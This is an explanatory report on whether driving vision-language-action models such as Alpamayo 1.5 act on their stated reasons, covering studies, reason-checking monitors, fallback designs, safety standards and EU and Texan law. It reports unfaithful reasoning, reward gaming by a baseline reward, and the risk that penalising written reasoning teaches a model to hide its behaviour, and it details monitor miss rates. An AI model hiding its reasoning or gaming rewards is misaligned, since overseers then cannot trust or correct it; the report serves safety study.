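In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier, larger relative of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge. They first judged the written reasons without looking at the trajectories. They found a third unreliable, mostly because the reasons described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Reasons for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

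Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a trajectory that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 trajectories (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 (3%) that did carry it out. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. The overall rates generalise less well, because the team chose the scenes for variety and one person labelled most of the outputs.

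Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a larger mismatch in the same model. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the side stated in its output, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for another model, AutoVLA.

However, this test classified direction by the side on which the trajectory ended, which can be misleading on a bend. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin. The car did move left within its lane, but the road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. Manalu and colleagues' test could count this as a contradiction. Alpamayo's reasons often describe small movements like this one, so 71 of 155 may understate the agreement. Yu and colleagues' figure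 of 74% is probably a better estimate when the reason itself is sound.

#### Does changing the text change the motion?

Manalu and colleagues also edited the models' reasons, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", while keeping the images the same. They subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision in its text moved the trajectory by 0.64 m on average, compared with 3.28 m when the cameras were blank. The text therefore had some influence, but much less than the images. AutoVLA and the research model ORION responded more when the text was missing or replaced with dots than when its meaning changed. Such a model's trajectory can agree with its stated reasons even when the meaning of those reasons has little effect on it.

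In another test, the team erased the object named in the reason from the camera images. The models stopped mentioning it, which shows that their text depended on the scene. But the new trajectory did not always follow the new reason.

*VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found that reasoning text had a stronger influence on Alpamayo 1.5. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on an empty simulated road with text about a car in the way, the vehicle travelled 20.1 m less than normal over 5.9 s. The CARLA simulator's roads looked unlike the model's training data, so the researchers treat the size of this effect as an upper limit. The two studies are compatible if the model relies more on text when the images are unfamiliar or show little of importance.

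ORION, by contrast, had the best overall match between text and driving of the models in the Uber study. One of its own reasons for braking shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.437 m, but the same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m. A string that repeated the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original. ORION was responding to something in the text other than its meaning. A reviewer who only checked whether the text and the motion agreed would have trusted this model most.

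Faithful reasoning can also cause accidents or delays if the reasons are false. On another simulated route, Alpamayo 1.5 generated reasoning about speed bumps and animals that did not exist and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route in all four.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions showed no statistical relationship with trajectory accuracy. A company therefore can't show that a driving model understands a scene by testing only its answers or only its trajectories.

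### Training better reasons, and AlpaJudge

Developers can reward a model during training for giving reasons that match its actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA did this with reinforcement learning. But rewarding only better driving does not necessarily improve the reasons. When Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models on 200 samples before and after such training, the trajectories often improved while the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

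Training directly on what a model writes is also risky, because penalising its written reasoning can teach it to hide what it does. The reasoning would then look better even though the behaviour had not improved.

NVIDIA's AlpaJudge model scores written reasons for driving decisions. NVIDIA calibrated it against human judgements and used it in developing Alpamayo 2 Edge to evaluate reasons, select training examples and provide rewards. 郑佳美 describes two versions. The first compares a model's reason with a reference explanation but does not receive the images, so it cannot detect an error that appears in both texts.

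The second version needs no reference. It receives images from the front cameras, the car's manoeuvres before and after the moment in question, and the written reason. Its score has two parts:

- 60% for whether the stated action is safe and matches what the car did
- 40% for whether the reason fits the images, includes the important factors and connects cause and effect correctly.

This version uses the car's later manoeuvres, so it is mainly for training and evaluation after the event. A passenger cannot use it to check whether the car's next manoeuvre will match the stated one.

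In one training experiment with a larger Alpamayo model, rewards from AlpaJudge raised the automated score by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. A baseline reward raised the automated score by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. The baseline reward had taught the model to score higher without giving reasons that people found much better, which supports NVIDIA's decision to calibrate AlpaJudge against human judgments.

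AlpaJudge's score still does not measure faithfulness, because a reason can fit the scene and the manoeuvre perfectly even if the model ignored it when choosing the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues show that their own critic, Pinocchio, has the same limitation. It checks each step of the reasoning against the images, the other steps and the action. Faithful reasoning must pass these checks, but unfaithful reasoning can pass them too. A model trained with Pinocchio did respond 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model to rare, artificially edited scenes, so the checks still seem useful.

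### Checking reasons while the car is driving

Yu and colleagues built monitors that compare each reason with its trajectory before the car follows it. The simplest one matches phrases such as "change lane left" against a list of movements. Another gives a language model the reason and the planned positions. The best version adds the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map, so that following a bend does not look like a lane change.

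The team tested the monitors on the 100 outputs with reliable reasons. The language model in these rows is Claude Opus 5.5.

| Monitor | Mismatches flagged (of 26) | Matching plans flagged (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Language model, positions only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Language model, positions and lane | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
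| Two-second distance check, reasons ignored | – | – | 4 | 33 |

The lane information improved the results with all four language models the team tried. With it, even a 4-billion-parameter model did better than Opus 5.5 did without it. But the best monitor missed two unsafe plans, both of which matched their stated reasons. This kind of monitor can't detect a dangerous manoeuvre when the stated reasons match it. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitors flagged 7 to 10, depending on the language model.

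The test was also easier than real driving in one respect, because people had already removed the unreliable reasons, which made up a third of the original outputs. A car would need another check to catch them.

The best monitor flagged 25 of the 100 plans. The driving model produces ten plans a second, so at that rate a remote reviewer would receive 2.5 requests a second from each car. People could not approve flagged plans one by one at this speed, although ordinary driving should produce fewer flags and consecutive plans would often share a fault. It would be better for a flag to trigger an automatic response, such as slowing down or using the conventional planner's path, and for people to study the flagged plans later.

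When a plan needs a person's approval, that person should see both the written reason and the proposed path drawn on the camera image or map. The local controller will follow that path, and the person can reject it whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### Why the strictest requirements go to the monitor and fallback

Engineers can analyse a braking rule line by line, but they have no comparable method for a planner with billions of parameters. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue for using the model as an assistant rather than as the trusted core of a machine, with a Simplex layer to keep the machine safe. Designers of driving models already do much the same. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based software outside the planner.

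ISO 26262, the main safety standard for faults in car electronics, permits a version of this arrangement. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two components so that one must meet level D in full and the other needs only ordinary quality management. The two must be independent enough that one fault cannot disable both.

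A simple calculation shows why this is attractive. If the planner makes dangerous plans at a rate r, and the monitor and fallback together fail to stop a fraction q of them, then dangerous plans take effect at the rate

r × q

Suppose the planner makes one dangerous plan every 100 hours and the target is one dangerous event in 10 million hours (all numbers are invented). Then q, the share of dangerous plans that the monitor misses, must be no more than 1 in 100,000. If the planner improves tenfold, q can be ten times larger, but the monitor must still catch all but 1 in 10,000 dangerous plans. Engineers can achieve and demonstrate such a low failure rate more easily for a small, fixed piece of software than for the planner.

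The argument fails when the same cause makes both layers fail. If 1% of the planner's dangerous plans result from an object that the monitor also cannot detect, dangerous events occur at least once every 10,000 hours, a thousand times more often than the target. Improving the monitor's logic won't prevent these events, because its input is wrong.

It also fails for semantic hazards such as the fire hose, because a monitor that recognises them would probably be a learned model itself. The strictest requirements would then apply to the kind of software the design was meant to avoid trusting. Waymo's partly learned validation layer has this problem.

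The fallback has to be safe where and when the machine uses it. The outage showed that stopping and asking for help, which may seem safe when engineers analyse one taxi, can cause harm when many taxis do it at once. An analysis of the fallback should include how often the planner will trigger it and how many machines might use it together.

### What the standards cover

Technical standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Some of the editions below address learned planners more directly than others.

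| Standard | What it covers | Does it address a learned planner? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in road vehicles' electronics and software | Not specifically |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in road vehicles when nothing has broken | Yes, through the limits of its performance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Yes, directly |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | The safety case for products that drive themselves | Yes, including machine learning |
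| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Not specifically |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots | Covers harmful autonomous decisions, but not how to test a language model |

The two older road-vehicle standards cover different causes of hazards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a crash of the planner's computer, while ISO 21448 covers cases where the computer works but the planner mistakes smoke for harmless mist. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions in which the system performs badly, including conditions they do not yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both approaches to AI, including training data, testing and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

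ISO 26262 also has engineers estimate the time between a fault and the harm it could cause, and the system has to detect the fault and respond within that time. This is useful when combining fast and slow layers. If a steering fault becomes dangerous after 0.5 s, a planner that takes 2 s to respond cannot be the safeguard.

UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It lists topics the argument should address but does not prescribe a particular design. A company could include tests of whether the reasons its planner gives match how the product moves, but the standard sets no pass mark for such tests.

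For robots, ISO 10218 focuses on measures such as protective stops, speed limits and safe distances, which work regardless of what chose the robot's task. ISO 13482, from which SafeGate took some of its hazard categories, is more relevant to planners because it treats a robot's wrong decisions as a source of hazards. A robot that brings the wrong medicine could therefore be unsafe under this standard even if it moves perfectly. But the 2014 edition predates language-model planners, so manufacturers have to work out how to test them.

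None of these standards sets a general limit on a plan's age or on the number of vehicles one remote worker may assist. Companies have to derive those limits from their own hazard analysis.

### European and Texan law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to robots and other machines sold in the EU. It requires an outside assessment of some systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. It is unclear whether that wording covers a model that no longer changes after sale.

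The regulation's focus on safety functions fits the engineering argument for strict monitors. If a language model only chooses which shelf to tidy and conventional software keeps the robot away from people, the outside assessment may leave out the model and cover only other parts of the robot. The case for assessing the model is much stronger if the manufacturer relies on it to recognise a child or a fire, because it is then performing a safety function.

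The regulation also requires a way to supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can give these simple commands without understanding why the planner produced its plan.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. It also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations, which is a particular danger for somebody who approves hundreds of plans a day. These duties are not yet in force. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as AI that manages critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into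 Force*). The act affects cars mainly through separate vehicle-approval laws, so its oversight duties do not apply directly to a robotaxi's planner.

Texas requires companies to get authorisation from its Department of Motor Vehicles before they run driverless vehicles commercially. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, introduced this requirement, which took effect in May 2026. A company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe condition, such as a stop, if the driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with the vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

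These rules apply whether or not the vehicle uses a language model, and they rely largely on the company's own declarations rather than a state test of the planner. The plan for emergency services could help firefighters move a car out of a scene like the one Zoox's taxi entered. But a vehicle's ability to stop safely is a weak test of a fleet, because stopped cars can add to congestion, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. A regulator could also ask each company how many requests its remote staff can answer at once, and what its cars will do when requests exceed that number.
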